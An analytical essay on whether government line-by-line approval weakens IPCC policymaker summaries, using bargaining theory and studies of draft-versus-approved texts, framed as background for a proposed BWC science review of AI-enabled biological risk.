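# Does Government Approval Weaken Scientific Assessments? The IPCC Record and AI-Enabled Biological Weapons Risk

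## How governments approve a scientific summary, and what counts as weakening it

A scientific assessment reviews the published research on a problem and sets out for decision-makers which conclusions the evidence supports and how strongly. Several intergovernmental bodies produce such assessments, and in some of them governments agree on the summary's wording line by line before publication. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the literature on climate change, and the 195 member governments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)*, 2025) then approve the Summary for Policymakers (SPM), which condenses the full report.

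Critics say this arrangement weakens the summary, because if any government can hold up a sentence, the text can be no stronger than the most reluctant government will accept. Supporters reply that approval also has a benefit. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, a study of how the IPCC's member states endorse its reports, notes a general expectation that governments will not dispute in other negotiations a statement they have already approved. A summary that no government had endorsed might be bolder but carry less weight.

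The same question now arises in arms control, where the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are negotiating a mechanism to review relevant science. In August 2026, they had not yet decided what role consensus would play in the bodies they plan to create, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). If they required consensus on the findings themselves, states would have to agree on what the evidence shows about artificial intelligence and biological weapons, including on findings that may affect their own security.

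The BWC, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Whether an activity is banned depends on its purpose, so the same bacterial culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. A paper from the Seventh BWC Review Conference reaffirms that the treaty's first article covers agents with no peaceful justification and applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields. The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state formally objects. They have no system for verifying compliance and no standing scientific body. The International Science Council (2025) points out that they have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations for scientific advice.

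Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harmful biological work. The term implies a comparison, such as between a novice with an AI model and the same novice with only textbooks and a search engine. Any claim about uplift therefore depends on who the person is, what help they would have had anyway, and whether the task is to answer questions about a procedure or to carry it out in a laboratory.

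### From draft to approved text

Governments help prepare an IPCC report well before the approval session. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), they decide whether to commission the report and agree on its outline, scope and timetable. Governments and observer organisations also nominate possible authors. The elected scientists who run each of the three working groups (on the physical science, on impacts, and on cutting emissions) then select the author teams from these nominees and from other experts known through their publications.

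The authors write the chapters without government delegates present. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for the SPM, which they prepare at the same time as the chapters. Expert reviewers comment on the first draft of the chapters. Experts and governments both review the second draft, and the draft SPM goes out for review in the same period. Each government sends a single integrated set of comments and should have at least eight weeks to do so. After the authors revise, governments send one more round of written comments on the final draft of the SPM before the meeting.

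The authors learn from these comments which statements governments will contest. De Pryck writes that they check that they can trace and defend the reasoning behind each statement, and that no statement crosses a government's "red line". This can lead them to censor themselves. They may also keep a contested statement and argue for it in the plenary, the meeting where delegates and authors go through the summary together.

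That meeting usually lasts a week. Authors sit on a podium, delegates sit in alphabetical order of country, and the session amends the draft in track changes, one sentence at a time. If no delegate asks for the floor, the sentence stands. If delegates object, the authors respond and may suggest a new formulation. If only a few delegations remain unsatisfied, the chair can send them into a "huddle", an informal conversation at the back of the room or in the corridor. If more remain unsatisfied, they go to a contact group, a formal parallel meeting that can run for several days, led by two government delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any wording agreed there returns to the plenary.

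Some disputes remain after all of this. The delegates can then agree to delete the sentence, or the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote to the summary or in the minutes of the session. Governments generally prefer the minutes because they do not like to be named in the summary. Text is approved when nobody asks to speak against it, so a delegation can let a sentence through without saying that it agrees.

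After the working group approves the SPM, the full Panel still has to accept it. The Panel may note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text.

The IPCC uses "approval" only for this line-by-line agreement. The underlying report gets "acceptance", which means that governments endorse the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject without negotiating each line. The cover must carry a notice that the report was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail". "Adoption" lies between the two, with governments endorsing the text section by section, roughly a page or less at a time. The Panel uses it mainly for the longer part of the Synthesis Report, the volume that draws the working groups' findings together, and approves that volume's SPM line by line like any other. Governments that "signed off" on an IPCC report therefore negotiated the wording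 of only a few pages and endorsed the rest as a whole.

The authors have more power to resist changes than the rules formally give them. Approval is supposed to signify that the SPM is consistent with the factual material in the underlying report. Under the procedures, the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, "should be consulted" to ensure this, which falls short of a formal veto. In practice, De Pryck observes, governments cannot modify a statement without the authors' consent unless they are ready to expose the organisation to severe criticism. So when a delegate proposes a sentence that contradicts the chapters, the authors can refuse it and expect to prevail, but they are under strong pressure to compromise on everything else.

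The IPCC says in a fact sheet that the authors' participation ensures that any change is consistent with the underlying report and scientifically robust. A consistency check can stop governments from approving a false or exaggerated sentence, but a sentence can still pass after losing most of its content. If a chapter finds that a quantity has doubled, the statement that it has "increased" is consistent with the chapter, and so is a summary that doesn't mention the quantity.

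### Calibrated language

IPCC authors express uncertainty in words with fixed meanings, known as calibrated language. Two scales do most of the work.

The likelihood scale attaches a probability to an outcome. *Separate Likelihood Scale with Seven Primary Terms* (2026) lists the scale's seven main terms and their ranges. An outcome is "likely" if its probability is at least 66 percent, "very likely" if it is at least 90 percent, and "virtually certain" if it is at least 99 percent. An outcome is "unlikely" at 33 percent or less, "very unlikely" at 10 percent or less, and "exceptionally unlikely" at 1 percent or less. "About as likely as not" covers probabilities from 33 to 66 percent.

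The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, without percentages, and expresses the authors' judgement of how far to trust a finding. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's use of these terms, describes it as a qualitative scale that combines the amount of evidence with the degree of expert agreement. Authors can therefore assign "high confidence" to a finding supported by many consistent studies, but not to one that rests on a few conflicting studies. They can also use the two scales together, for example by expressing high confidence in an estimate that an event is unlikely.

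The upper likelihood ranges overlap by design. Anything "very likely" (at least 90 percent) is also "likely" (at least 66 percent). If a delegation asks for "likely" in place of "very likely", the statement remains true and consistent with the chapter. The authors can object only that it understates what they know, because it lowers the minimum probability by 24 percentage points.

Fixed terms make such changes easier to measure, because comparing two texts reveals a move from "high" to "medium" confidence. But *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, cites criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. A changed term may therefore correct an earlier misuse. The effect of a lowered term on readers is also hard to know. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*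 criticized the SPM on climate impacts for printing no numbers beside these words, although research had shown that people translate them into a wide range of figures.

### The forms of dilution

Dilution here means a change that makes a summary say less than the evidence in the underlying report supports, whatever the motive. A delegate who wants to protect an industry and one who honestly finds a sentence confusing can propose the same edit.

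Suppose a draft summary says, "Fertiliser use has very likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers since 1990 (high confidence; see chart)." The chart breaks the data down by country, and the chapters fully support the sentence. Delegates could weaken the sentence in any of these ways.

| Form | The sentence after the change | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | "Fertiliser use has likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers since 1990 (medium confidence; see chart)." | Part of the strength of the evidence |
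| Vaguer wording | "Agricultural practices have affected water quality in parts of the region." | The cause, the amount and the date |
| Added caveat | "Although records are incomplete and levels vary with rainfall, fertiliser use has very likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers since 1990 (high confidence; see chart)." | Nothing strictly, but the doubt now comes first |
| Omission | "Nitrate levels in the region's rivers have very likely doubled since 1990 (high confidence; see chart)." | The cause |
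| Removal of a figure | "Fertiliser use has very likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers since 1990 (high confidence)." | The comparison between countries |

None of the five altered sentences is false, but some of the alterations are much easier for an outsider to detect than others. A program can count lowered confidence terms. Vaguer wording needs a reader to judge how much information has been lost, and two readers may disagree. An added caveat is harder still to detect, because every word of it may be accurate and it may also appear in the chapter, twenty pages further on. An omission can be detected only by comparing the approved text with the draft or the chapter. A study that counts only confidence terms would record the vaguest sentence in the table as having lost one "very likely" and one "high confidence", when it has lost nearly all its information.

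Many edits that soften a sentence do not dilute it. Suppose the river chapter rests on records from only three of forty rivers. The added caveat would then correct a sentence that claimed too much. De Pryck judges that most government comments make the SPM clearer, and that some connect overly abstract statements to practical reality. Delegates can also ask for a sharper sentence than the authors wrote. Every summary leaves out nearly all of what it summarises. IPCC rules foresee an SPM of 5 to 10 pages for a Synthesis Report whose longer part runs to 30 to 50 pages and itself condenses several volumes. A finding's absence from an SPM is therefore weak evidence of dilution, though it is better evidence if the authors had included the finding in their draft and it disappeared during the approval week.

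### Weaker than what?

A summary can be judged weak by comparison with its draft, the chapter behind it, or what later turns out to be true. In the rivers example, the authors' draft read "very likely doubled". Suppose the chapter had only "likely doubled", and the plenary cut the summary to "likely". Twenty years later, better records show that fertiliser had tripled the nitrate. The approved sentence is then weaker than the draft, as strong as the chapter, and too weak given what turned out to be true. A critic and a defender of the procedure could both cite it accurately.

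Comparing the approved summary with the authors' final draft comes closest to isolating the effect of the plenary, because little else happens between the two texts. The comparison is also feasible, because the IPCC undertakes to publish the drafts sent out for formal review, with the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, once a report is final. But by the time of the final draft, governments have agreed on the outline and commented in writing, and the authors know that governments must still approve the text, so the draft does not show what scientists would write if no government were going to read it. If the authors gave way in advance, the plenary will have little left to cut, and a draft that passes almost unchanged may reflect successful pressure as easily as no pressure. Authors who expect to lose ground could also make stronger claims in the draft to leave room for concessions,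 in which case the cuts would overstate the damage.

The definition of dilution requires comparing the approved SPM with the underlying report. Governments do not negotiate the report line by line, so its wording is less exposed to their pressure, and the comparison can also reveal findings that never reached the draft SPM. Matching the two texts is difficult because a sentence in the summary may draw on several chapters whose authors used different terms, and someone has to decide which passage it should reflect. The plenary can also affect the report itself, because after acceptance authors may still change the chapters where necessary for consistency with the approved SPM. In principle, a concession in the summary could therefore lead to a change in the report. Lead authors must identify such changes in writing, so a researcher can check the chapter as it stood before the session.

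Comparing a summary with what later proved true is the only test that would expose a mistake shared by authors and governments. If the chapters themselves were too cautious, a summary could reproduce them faithfully and still mislead readers about the danger. But because this comparison measures only outcomes, it is a poor guide to why a prediction fell short. A government may have been reluctant, scientists may have set a high bar for their own claims, or the evidence may not have existed at the time. Many projections are also conditional, so events test them only if the assumed conditions come about.

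## What bargaining theory predicts when every state can block a sentence

The theoretical case for dilution comes from the study of treaties. In a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal set out what scholars now call the law of the least ambitious program. The law holds that when a regulation needs the agreement of every significant party, and states judge each measure on its own merits, they will do no more together than the least enthusiastic of them is willing to accept. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz write that the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, that states choose according to the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

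Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments or political pressure could sometimes move a reluctant state. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. Supporters of an IPCC sentence can't adopt it without the other delegations, so every delegation in the room is potentially pivotal. A government that sends no delegation gives up that power. The United States did so in February 2025, when the Trump administration kept its delegation from an IPCC meeting in China, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

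Underdal was writing about regulations, and a finding about river pollution does not oblige anyone to regulate fertiliser. But governments may treat a finding almost as a commitment if they expect others to cite it against them later. Stavins helped lead the drafting of the 2014 SPM's section on international cooperation. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he wrote that nearly all the delegates in that section's contact group rejected text they considered inconsistent with their positions in the UN climate negotiations. Underdal's law should therefore apply most strongly to sentences that have consequences outside the report.

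### A minimum rule with a floor

The fertiliser sentence can serve as a small model. Its possible versions run from 0 to 4:

| Level | Version of the sentence |
|---|---|
| 4 | "Fertiliser use has very likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers since 1990 (high confidence)." |
| 3 | "Fertiliser use has likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers since 1990 (medium confidence)." |
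| 2 | "Fertiliser use has increased nitrate levels in the region's rivers." |
| 1 | "Agricultural practices have affected water quality in parts of the region." |
| 0 | The summary omits the finding. |

Five states, A to E, must agree on one version of a sentence, where a higher number means a stronger version. Each state has a limit, the strongest version it will accept. If the limits are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, the strongest version that all five accept is version 1, the lowest limit. The average limit, 3, has no effect on the result. The result would be the same if C and D accepted version 4, because only a change in E's position can strengthen the text.

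van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, derive the same minimum rule in a game-theoretic model of consensus bodies, and their model also shows what determines each state's limit. Three quantities raise it: the state's benefit from having any agreed decision, the cost of casting a veto, and the future cooperation that a veto would put at risk. The limit is the sum of these three, divided by the harm that each extra unit of strength does to the state. Suppose that E gains 1 from having an agreed text, pays 1 to veto, risks no future cooperation, and loses 2 for each step up the scale. Its limit is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If the harm doubles to 4 per step, the limit falls to 0.5, and E will accept no version of the sentence at all. If instead the cost of a veto rises from 1 to 5, the limit rises to 3. These numbers are invented, and van Elteren and Kleshnina likewise assume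 their payoffs instead of estimating them from negotiating records.

The model still lacks the authors, who can refuse wording that no longer reflects the chapter. Their floor is the weakest version they will defend as a fair statement of the evidence. If the minimum falls below the floor, the sentence is dropped. With the floor at 2, the model gives these results:

| Limits of A, B, C, D, E | Minimum | Approved text |
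|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3 | Version 3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 2 | Version 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | Version 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 1 | No sentence |

One reluctant state and five reluctant states can produce the same text, so readers cannot tell from the approved wording alone how many governments were reluctant. Because of the floor, when E's limit drops from 2 to 1, the summary loses the finding altogether instead of stating it more weakly. Firm authors protect readers from an empty sentence, but the finding may be omitted as a result.

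The floor may also shift. Crippa and Bayer (2026) examined government comments on the draft of the latest SPM on cutting emissions and found that a section's authors were more likely to accept comments from their own countries' governments. Authors also have to consider what happens if they refuse. Stavins told the journalist Daniel Grossman, in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Après Paris, What Next for IPCC Reports?* (2015), that he "eventually gave in" because he believed the governments would otherwise not have approved the summary. An author who believes the whole summary is at risk has a lower floor than one who risks losing only a single sentence.

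### The arithmetic of many vetoes

Adding a state can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. In a body as large as the IPCC, even rare objections can affect most sentences. Suppose each of the 195 members independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence. The probability that nobody objects is 0.99^195, or about 14 percent. About six sentences in seven would therefore draw at least one objection, even though each government would accept about 99 percent of the text. With only 12 members, about 89 percent of sentences would draw no objection.

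Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, drew a similar lesson for treaties, calling Underdal's law "properly pessimistic" and proposing to limit key climate agreements to the most important countries. But a summary approved by a dozen governments would carry less authority. Chris Field, who co-chaired the 2014 assessment of climate impacts, told Grossman that agreement among all the governments makes the summary "phenomenally more powerful than anything scientists could produce by themselves".

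The 14 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that members object independently, which is unrealistic. Governments with similar interests coordinate, and one delegation may stay silent because another has already raised its point. If the 195 members formed 13 blocs of 15, and each bloc objected as one with a probability of 1 percent, about 88 percent of sentences would pass without objection. Objections also cluster on particular subjects. Suppose that no member objects to nine sentences in ten, while each member objects to the tenth with a probability of 10 percent. The average objection rate is still 1 percent, but 90 percent of the text passes and the contested tenth almost never does. This second pattern would matter more to a critic than the overall pass rate suggests, because the contested tenth may contain the most politically important findings.

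Delegates also ask for clearer or sharper wording, so an objection doesn't necessarily weaken a sentence. If only one objection in three sought weaker wording, there would be about a 52 percent chance, under the original assumptions, that nobody asked for it, and the authors could still refuse some of the requests that were made. A count of interventions therefore measures how contested a text was rather than how much it was weakened.

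### What breaks the minimum rule

Underdal's condition that states consider each measure on its own merits rules out trades. Suppose the same summary also has a sentence on how little rich countries have paid to clean up rivers in poorer ones. State E wants a weak fertiliser sentence and a strong funding sentence, while State A wants the reverse. If states negotiate the sentences separately, both stop at version 1. Now suppose each step up lowers a state's payoff by 2 on the sentence it wants weak and raises it by 3 on the sentence it wants strong. If both sentences rise from version 1 to version 4, each state loses 6 and gains 9, so each does better by accepting a sentence it would have blocked in separate negotiations.

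Such a trade is difficult when the plenary approves one sentence at a time, because the state that concedes first has to trust the other to concede later. It is easier in a contact group that negotiates several sentences together. The authors also limit what governments can trade, since no trade can make a sentence stronger than its chapter supports. Trades can also weaken a text, as when two delegations support each other's objections so that neither has to object alone.

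Governments can also trade outside the text. Hovi and Sprinz describe the European Community's negotiation of a directive on large combustion plants in the 1980s, which required unanimity. The United Kingdom was the least ambitious party. Other members compensated the United Kingdom's coalition partners until it was isolated. It kept its veto throughout, but using it alone had become less attractive, and it made concessions.

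Being seen to block a sentence may similarly deter delegates in a scientific meeting, where they have to object in front of the authors. This deterrent should grow stronger as the evidence improves. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025) lists the IPCC's successive statements on human influence. In 1995, the panel found that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate. By the sixth assessment, governments had approved a statement calling it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The power to veto had not kept the finding at its 1995 strength, though it is unclear from this sequence whether governments delayed any of the steps.

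States that want stronger text can also veto a vague replacement. If A will accept nothing below version 3 and E will accept nothing above version 1, they cannot agree on any version. But if E would accept version 3 and is only holding out for a weaker one, A's refusal may secure the stronger sentence.

The order in which states vote on proposals affects which one passes. Hovi and Sprinz consider two states that would both accept either of two programmes rather than keep the status quo. If they vote on the more ambitious programme first, the less ambitious state can safely veto it, because the other will then accept the weaker one. If they vote in the opposite order, the more ambitious programme wins. An IPCC plenary starts from the authors' draft, so where the draft is the stronger version, states can gain by objecting, and the approved wording could be weaker than the minimum rule predicts.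 van Elteren and Kleshnina find a related effect in repeated negotiations, where the threat to stop cooperating after a veto loses credibility if proposers can always offer something milder.

The outcome also depends on what happens if no state gives way. Hovi and Sprinz note that unanimity often protects the existing arrangement, whether or not it is the least ambitious option. In 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the effects of the European Court of Justice's rulings, and failed because they needed unanimous support. In a dispute over an IPCC sentence, deletion favours the state that would prefer silence, while recording the disagreement favours the sentence's supporters. The IPCC's principles require "all best endeavours to reach consensus" rather than consensus itself, so a disputed sentence can survive with a footnote. In 2007, the SPM on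 cutting emissions kept a sentence about the potential share of nuclear power in electricity supply, with a footnote saying that Austria could not agree with it. If E accepted such a footnote in the last row of the table, version 4 could survive.

A state that prefers any report to none will accept stronger wording than it otherwise would, because it would lose something it values if the session failed. A government that wants strong text may likewise give up a few strong sentences to save the whole summary. Not all governments have this preference. In October 2025, governments failed for the first time to agree on a summary of the UN's Global Environment Outlook, according to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries objected to language on subjects such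 as gender and conflict. The UN published the full report of more than 1,200 pages without a negotiated summary. A minimum rule applied to one sentence at a time cannot represent this outcome, because the states rejected the summary as a whole.

### How a text can grow while its claims shrink

A delegation that cannot get a sentence deleted may ask for a qualification instead. If the qualification is accurate, the authors have little reason to refuse, and the sentence's supporters may accept it to keep the finding. Other delegations can then ask for their own. If five states each add a ten-word clause to a twenty-word sentence, it grows to seventy words, and its main claim may apply only to some places, periods or conditions. Removing a clause is harder than adding it, because the delegation that asked for it can object to the shorter version.

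Field told Grossman that the 2014 impacts summary remained fully consistent with the science, although some statements had become "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". A statement can carry any number of caveats and still be consistent with the underlying chapter. Skea's example of overused likelihood language is a sentence in the Fifth Assessment's Synthesis Report stating that countries' emission pledges for 2020 do not fit cost-effective paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C, but do not rule out meeting that goal. A reader has to decode a probability range and a double negative to learn whether the pledges are sufficient. Authors can write such sentences without government involvement, so the wording alone does not show whether governments caused it.

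Extra words can also make a claim more exact. Another of Skea's examples is a footnote that defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without substantial emission cuts, such as capturing at least 90 percent of a power plant's carbon dioxide. The definition lengthens the summary but closes a loophole. Anyone using word counts therefore has to read the added words to tell definitions from restrictions.

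### Predictions that evidence can test

In the model, higher stakes mean that each step does more harm to the states concerned, which lowers their limits. Objections should therefore come mainly from governments with something to lose, and concentrate on sentences that assign responsibility, compare countries or affect money or security, as findings about AI and biological weapons could. Uncertain findings may also attract objections, whatever the stakes, so a fair test would compare sentences with equally strong evidence. If delegations objected as often to a finding on ocean chemistry as to one on climate finance, bargaining over national interests would be a poor explanation.

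Summaries should also lose high-stakes findings more often than low-stakes findings with similar support. Where authors refuse any wording weaker than a set minimum, this effect should be larger than any weakening of confidence terms, because wording below that minimum never reaches the approved text.

High-stakes sentences that survive approval should gain more caveats than other sentences, and most of those caveats should narrow the claim. Governments may also resist new findings more than findings they have approved before. Van Elteren and Kleshnina found a comparable pattern in 366 proposals to the Antarctic Treaty's consultative meetings, which also decide by consensus. Governments adopted 80 percent of revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38 percent of proposals for new ones. Among proposals that the researchers could follow for two meetings,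 the figures were 97 and 83 percent, so part of the gap reflects delay. Many of the revisions also came from scheduled reviews, so the veto may explain only some of the difference.

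## Comparing drafts with the approved text

If governments weaken a summary, comparing the authors' draft with the approved text should show the loss. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) makes that comparison for eight SPMs, three from the working groups and one from the Synthesis Report in each of the Fourth (2007) and Fifth (2013 and 2014) Assessment Reports. It compares the draft that governments receive for their last round of written comments with the published summary, so its figures cover both the authors' response to those comments and the changes made at the plenary.

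All eight summaries grew between draft and approval. Excluding words in figures and tables, the average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words for the 2007 summaries and from 8,309 to 10,518 for the four later ones. Individual increases ranged from 17 to 53 percent. The number of figures rose in four summaries and fell in two, the 2007 summary on impacts and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions. Those two also had the most deletions relative to additions, with 47 and 33 words deleted for every 100 added, compared with 7 to 17 in the other six.

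Both of those plenaries were unusually tense. The tension may have caused the cuts, but Mach and colleagues point out that heavy rewriting before the meeting, if it happened, could also have caused the tension by presenting delegates with a lot of unfamiliar text.

The researchers also followed nine passages from the Fifth Assessment Report that published commentary had identified as politically sensitive. Two concern Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate.

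| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| Variation between decades and the warming "hiatus" | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Transformation of societies | Impacts, 2014 | 163 | 153 |
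| Box on Article 2 | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | Mitigation, 2014 | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
| Box on Article 2 | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

Six passages grew, one barely changed, and two lost most or all of their text. This pattern resembles the bargaining model with a floor, in which a contested finding either survives, often with more words around it, or disappears. But the nine passages are not a fair sample of sensitive text, because commentators had already noticed them, and commentators are more likely to notice a deletion than a subtle change of verb.

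The subject of the two boxes on Article 2 was equally close to the climate negotiations in both meetings, but one box grew by a third in length and the other was removed later the same year. High stakes alone cannot explain the difference. Mach and colleagues attribute much of it to how the scientists in the chair ran each session.

### One summary followed through every stage

For the 2014 summary on impacts, the researchers also had the version that the authors prepared between the written comments and the plenary, so they could separate changes made before the plenary from changes made during it. They counted 886 revisions, treating changes to the same sentence as separate revisions when the reasons for them differed. The authors made 598 of these, about two-thirds, before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it.

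The plenary made about a third of the changes, so a study confined to the approval week would miss most of the editing. But the plenary's changes accounted for 46 percent of the added length. On average, a plenary revision added nearly 1.8 times as many words as an earlier one.

Mach and colleagues then assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Before the plenary, authors revised mainly for clarity (20 percent of purposes), scientific rigour (18 percent) and explanation (12 percent). Policy relevance rose from 6 percent of purposes before the plenary to 15 percent during it, the comprehensiveness of examples from 8 to 15 percent, and changes of emphasis and balance, which the researchers call nuances of expert judgement, from 12 to 17 percent. Three long tables of examples passed fairly quickly, perhaps because authors could satisfy a delegation by adding another example.

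The category closest to dilution is "degree of qualification", which accounts for 55 purposes before the plenary and 34 during it, or about 5 and 6 percent. The totals combine qualifications added with qualifications removed, and a weakening edit could fall under several other categories, so these figures are only weak evidence that hedging was a small part of what governments obtained. In the fertiliser example, a delegate might ask to replace "fertiliser use" with "agricultural practices" for balance, and to add a clause about incomplete records for rigour. The sentence would then be less informative, even though both requests had respectable purposes.

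The people who assigned purposes to the revisions also had a stake in the answer. Field, the working group's co-chair, co-wrote the paper, and the team writes that its coding relied on "deep familiarity" with the revisions and the reasons for them. Outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct those reasons, but they would also have been less inclined to share Field's view of the process, which he called "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. In the same article, Gabriel Chan objected that the study had not tested how well the summaries represent the full reports. Dilution, as defined here, can't be measured without that comparison, because a summary can be longer and clearer than its draft and still claim less than the chapters it summarizes.

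The draft is not always right, either. The IPCC warns that its drafts are not results of the assessment, and some of the 598 early revisions will have corrected the authors' own mistakes.

### Readability

Researchers have also asked whether approval makes the text harder to read. Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which rises as sentences and words get shorter:

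206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

IPCC summaries from 1990 to 2014 had an average score of about 20, compared with 50 for tabloid newspaper articles about them. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions scored 6.7, the lowest of any document in the sample. Its score had dropped 5.3 points between draft and approval, the largest fall the researchers found. Scores fell for five of the eight summaries, all approved at sessions the Earth Negotiations Bulletin had described as tense, and rose for the other three, all approved at sessions it had described as cooperative.

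Mach and colleagues applied the same formula to the same eight summaries and got different results for three of them. They had removed the chapter references that follow each statement and all text from figures and tables, which Barkemeyer and colleagues had included inconsistently.

| Summary | Growth in words | Words deleted per 100 added | Reading ease, Mach and colleagues | Reading ease, Barkemeyer and colleagues |
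|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 7 | Rose | Fell |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 47 | Fell | Fell |
| Mitigation, 2007 | 53% | 11 | Fell | Rose |
| Synthesis, 2007 | 31% | 17 | Rose | Rose |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 13 | Rose | Fell |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 12 | Rose | Rose |
| Mitigation, 2014 | 27% | 33 | Fell | Fell |
| Synthesis, 2014 | 35% | 9 | Fell | Fell |

With the cleaner text, the link between tension and readability holds in five of the eight cases instead of all eight, which is too weak a pattern to rely on. The two studies still agree about the 2014 mitigation summary, where both the readability score and the content got worse.

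Mach and colleagues added five measures from Coh-Metrix, a program for linguistic analysis. The most consistent change was that seven of the eight summaries repeated and connected their words and ideas more explicitly by the end of the process. Five of the eight also used more concrete words. On several measures, the IPCC's summaries were about as readable as professionally edited ones from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, although all but one of the IPCC's used more abstract and jargon-heavy language.

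None of this is direct evidence of dilution, because a reading-ease formula does not measure meaning. "Fertiliser use has very likely doubled nitrate levels in the region's rivers" scores about 40. "Fertiliser use has changed nitrate levels in the region's rivers" scores about 53. The second sentence is easier to read because it omits the effect's size, direction and probability. Adding a footnote that closes a loophole can also lower readability.

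### Tone and confidence terms

Barkemeyer and colleagues also measured tone, using software that counts words with positive and negative associations. Newspaper and magazine coverage of the reports was more pessimistic than the summaries, and tabloids were the most pessimistic. The summaries relied on restrained words such as "important" and "knowledge". "Risk" alone accounted for about a tenth of all the positive or negative terms the software found in them. Because this comparison is between summaries and journalism, it can't show whether governments influenced the summaries' restrained tone.

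In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 3,191 calibrated terms for confidence and likelihood in the 2013 report on physical science, covering the approved summary, the longer technical summary and the chapters. They scored confidence from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.3 in the approved summary and between 3.1 and 3.5 in the other parts, whose wording governments did not negotiate. The results for likelihood terms were similar. The language was cautious throughout, and the strongest terms made up no more than 8 percent of the total in any part.

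The approved summary did not score lower than the text behind it, which is the best quantitative evidence that delegates did not routinely bargain "high confidence" down to "medium". This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a summary should pick out the most important findings. If those are also the best established, its average should be higher than that of the chapters, so an equal score could hide some downgrading. Second, an average can miss deletions. If a draft has five findings with medium confidence, scored 3, and five with high confidence, scored 4, the plenary could delete one of each and the average would stay at 3.5.

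The choice of report also affects the comparison. Physical-science reports contain little about which countries should act or pay, so bargaining theory predicts less pressure on them than on reports about cutting emissions. Thomas Stocker, who co-chaired the 2013 physical-science report, told reporters that all its key messages and charts remained after approval. "The essence of this was not changed," he says in Scientific American's *Spot the Differences in New IPCC Report*, which printed the approved summary so that readers could compare it with the leaked drafts.

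Word counts may miss some weakening. *Discouraging climate action through implicit argumentation* (Kanerva and Krizsán, 2021) examines how sentences in a Fifth Assessment summary carry more than one point of view, as when "although" concedes a point to an imagined opponent. The paper argues that such wording discourages climate action. However, the published text does not show whether a delegate or an author added the concession.

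### The 2022 summary on cutting emissions

The newest measurements cover only the written-comment stage of the 2022 SPM on cutting emissions. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) reports that the text grew by 28 percent, from 17,359 words to 22,212, when the IPCC authors revised it after government comments. The two versions had a Levenshtein similarity of 0.51 and a cosine similarity of 0.75.

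Levenshtein similarity is based on the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0, for texts with nothing in common, and 1, for identical texts. The draft was 78 percent as long as the revision, so the score would have been about 0.78 if the authors had only inserted new material. The score of 0.51 means that they also rewrote or moved a good deal of the original text.

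Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears in the two texts, giving more weight to distinctive words. It ignores word order, so moving a paragraph leaves the score unchanged.

These numbers measure how much a text changed, not whether it became weaker. "Likely" and "unlikely" have a Levenshtein similarity of 0.75, although they have opposite meanings. Replacing "very likely" with "likely" changes the meaning much less but gives a lower similarity, 0.55.

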